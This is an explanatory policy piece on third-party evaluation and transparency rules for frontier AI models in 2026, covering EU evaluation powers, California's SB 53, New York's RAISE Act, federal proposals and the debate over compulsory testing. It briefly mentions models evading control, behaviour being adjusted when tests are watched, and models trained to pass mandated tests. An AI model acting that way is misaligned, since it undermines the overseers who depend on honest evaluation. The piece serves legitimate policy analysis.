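The European Commission has a separate power to evaluate models to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to its *Article 92* page. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. Its detailed rules for these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), entered into force on 10 August 2026.

The rules allow much deeper access than most evaluators get. The Commission can request the model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and can ask to inspect and modify the system while using it. It can demand every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would record the testing. Otherwise, a developer could watch the tests and adjust the model's behaviour. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*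 (Uuk, 2026) raised this danger when welcoming the provision in the draft.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It has five years from the offence to do so. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. For this it needs only an initial finding that the developer broke the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

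When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technology risks, considered the draft version of these criteria too weak. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency considers its experts' employment in the drug industry over the past three years, and its food safety agency asks experts to declare interests from the past five years.

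The final regulation addresses some of Uuk's objections. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. But the regulation still sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job with a developer. Uuk wanted one because experts might write favourable reports to secure future jobs. The list of ties that the Commission must consider also leaves out job talks, like those a METR evaluator held with Anthropic, though an expert might have to declare them.

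The regulation also does not require evaluation results to be published. Uuk had proposed a public summary with trade secrets removed. Without one, users might keep relying on a public model card that understates a risk, even after the Commission has found that the developer understated it. The regulation sets no minimum length for evaluations and does not require the Commission to test every model, so a thorough check is possible but not guaranteed.

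### California's rule against misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has stricter rules for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that achieves the same abilities with less computing power may fall outside the law, so a state department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

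A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, including the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Developers can put all of this in a system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

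The requirement about third-party evaluators is modest. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. A developer that used them doesn't have to disclose how many days they had or whether the developer could block their conclusions.

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or its management. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their safety frameworks, the published documents that explain how they assess and manage such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

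This rule therefore does not cover most of the weaknesses in model cards. A developer that published a hallucination rate of 5% when the true rate was 30% would not break SB 53 unless the error also misled people about a catastrophic risk. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, might still apply.

The ban also exempts any statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap in its bioweapons filters when it rated the risk in February 2026. So if anyone challenged that rating, the harder issue would probably be whether a reasonable developer would have checked every platform.

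SB 53 also doesn't explicitly require developers to correct a transparency report when they learn it was wrong. They must publish a new report for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Large developers must also send summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally to the state, normally every three months, but the public can't see these summaries.

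Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only large developers can be penalized, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million.

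SB 53 relies partly on employees to reveal what outsiders can't see. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. An earlier version required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law leaves them out.

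Developers can still create a binding duty for themselves. A large developer must explain in its framework how it approaches outside assessment and how it incorporates national, international and industry standards, and it can face a penalty for failing to comply with that framework. Voluntary standards such as AEF-1 and STREAM have no legal force of their own, but a company that committed to one of them in its framework could face a penalty for breaking that commitment. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

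### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the changes brought the law closer to California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same requirement about third-party evaluators as California's law and the same ban on misleading statements, including its good-faith exception.

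New York's law is stricter in some ways. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. People harmed by a misleading statement can't sue under the Act, so enforcement again depends on the attorney general.

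A new state office will administer the law, and large developers will share its costs. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to ask for more detail about outside tests, such as what access evaluators had and what limits applied to what they could publish. California's law gives no agency a similar general power to expand the transparency reports.

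### Proposals in 2026

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes ideas from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry. California went further on 18 November, when it published a report commissioned by its governor that recommends independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the governor-elect has promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

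Two proposals in Congress followed a day later. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced a SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues think the chances of quick federal action are low but "far from zero", and consider the states more promising.

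Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a federal law that would make outside checks compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
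- The government could block training that it considered too risky.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in December. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks had argued in September that safety was up to developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

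The accusation of regulatory capture is partly convincing, because Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, and a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none. The accusation is less convincing as an objection to the plan's last element, since a government that could block risky training could block Anthropic's too.

People who want more regulation also criticize Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Sacks and Karpf both distrust a leading company's role in writing the rules, but only Sacks would leave safety to developers.

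International agreement is weaker still. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies the Paris Call as a "diplomatic statement".

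The declaration creates no enforceable duty to publish information, report it accurately or accept checks. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration "lacks teeth".

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory testing is that companies with the most to hide can avoid voluntary tests. A company that accepts a delay for testing may also fall behind rivals that don't, and a rule that applies to every company removes much of that disadvantage. A ban on false statements is also hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can check them. California's attorney general, for example, can punish a misleading risk assessment, but first needs evidence from an employee, an incident or an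 evaluator.

Opponents of legal requirements can argue that the science of evaluation is unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees benefits in outside assessment, still calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. If a law required a particular test, developers might train their models to pass it, and regulators might keep requiring it long after it had become too easy.

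Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would assess. Uuk suggested accepting recent ties to developers until August 2028, then applying stricter rules. That would let evaluators start work sooner, but their early reports would be less independent. Giving evaluators deep access also increases the risk of leaks. Industry lobbyists objected to a draft of the EU Code, arguing that frequent reports would divert safety staff to redundant paperwork.

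These arguments are stronger against requiring a certain test score for release than against requiring companies to give evaluators access and let them publish. They also apply less to factual claims about a company's own practices. For example, an auditor with access to the records could check whether a filter ran on every platform without needing better tests of what models can do.
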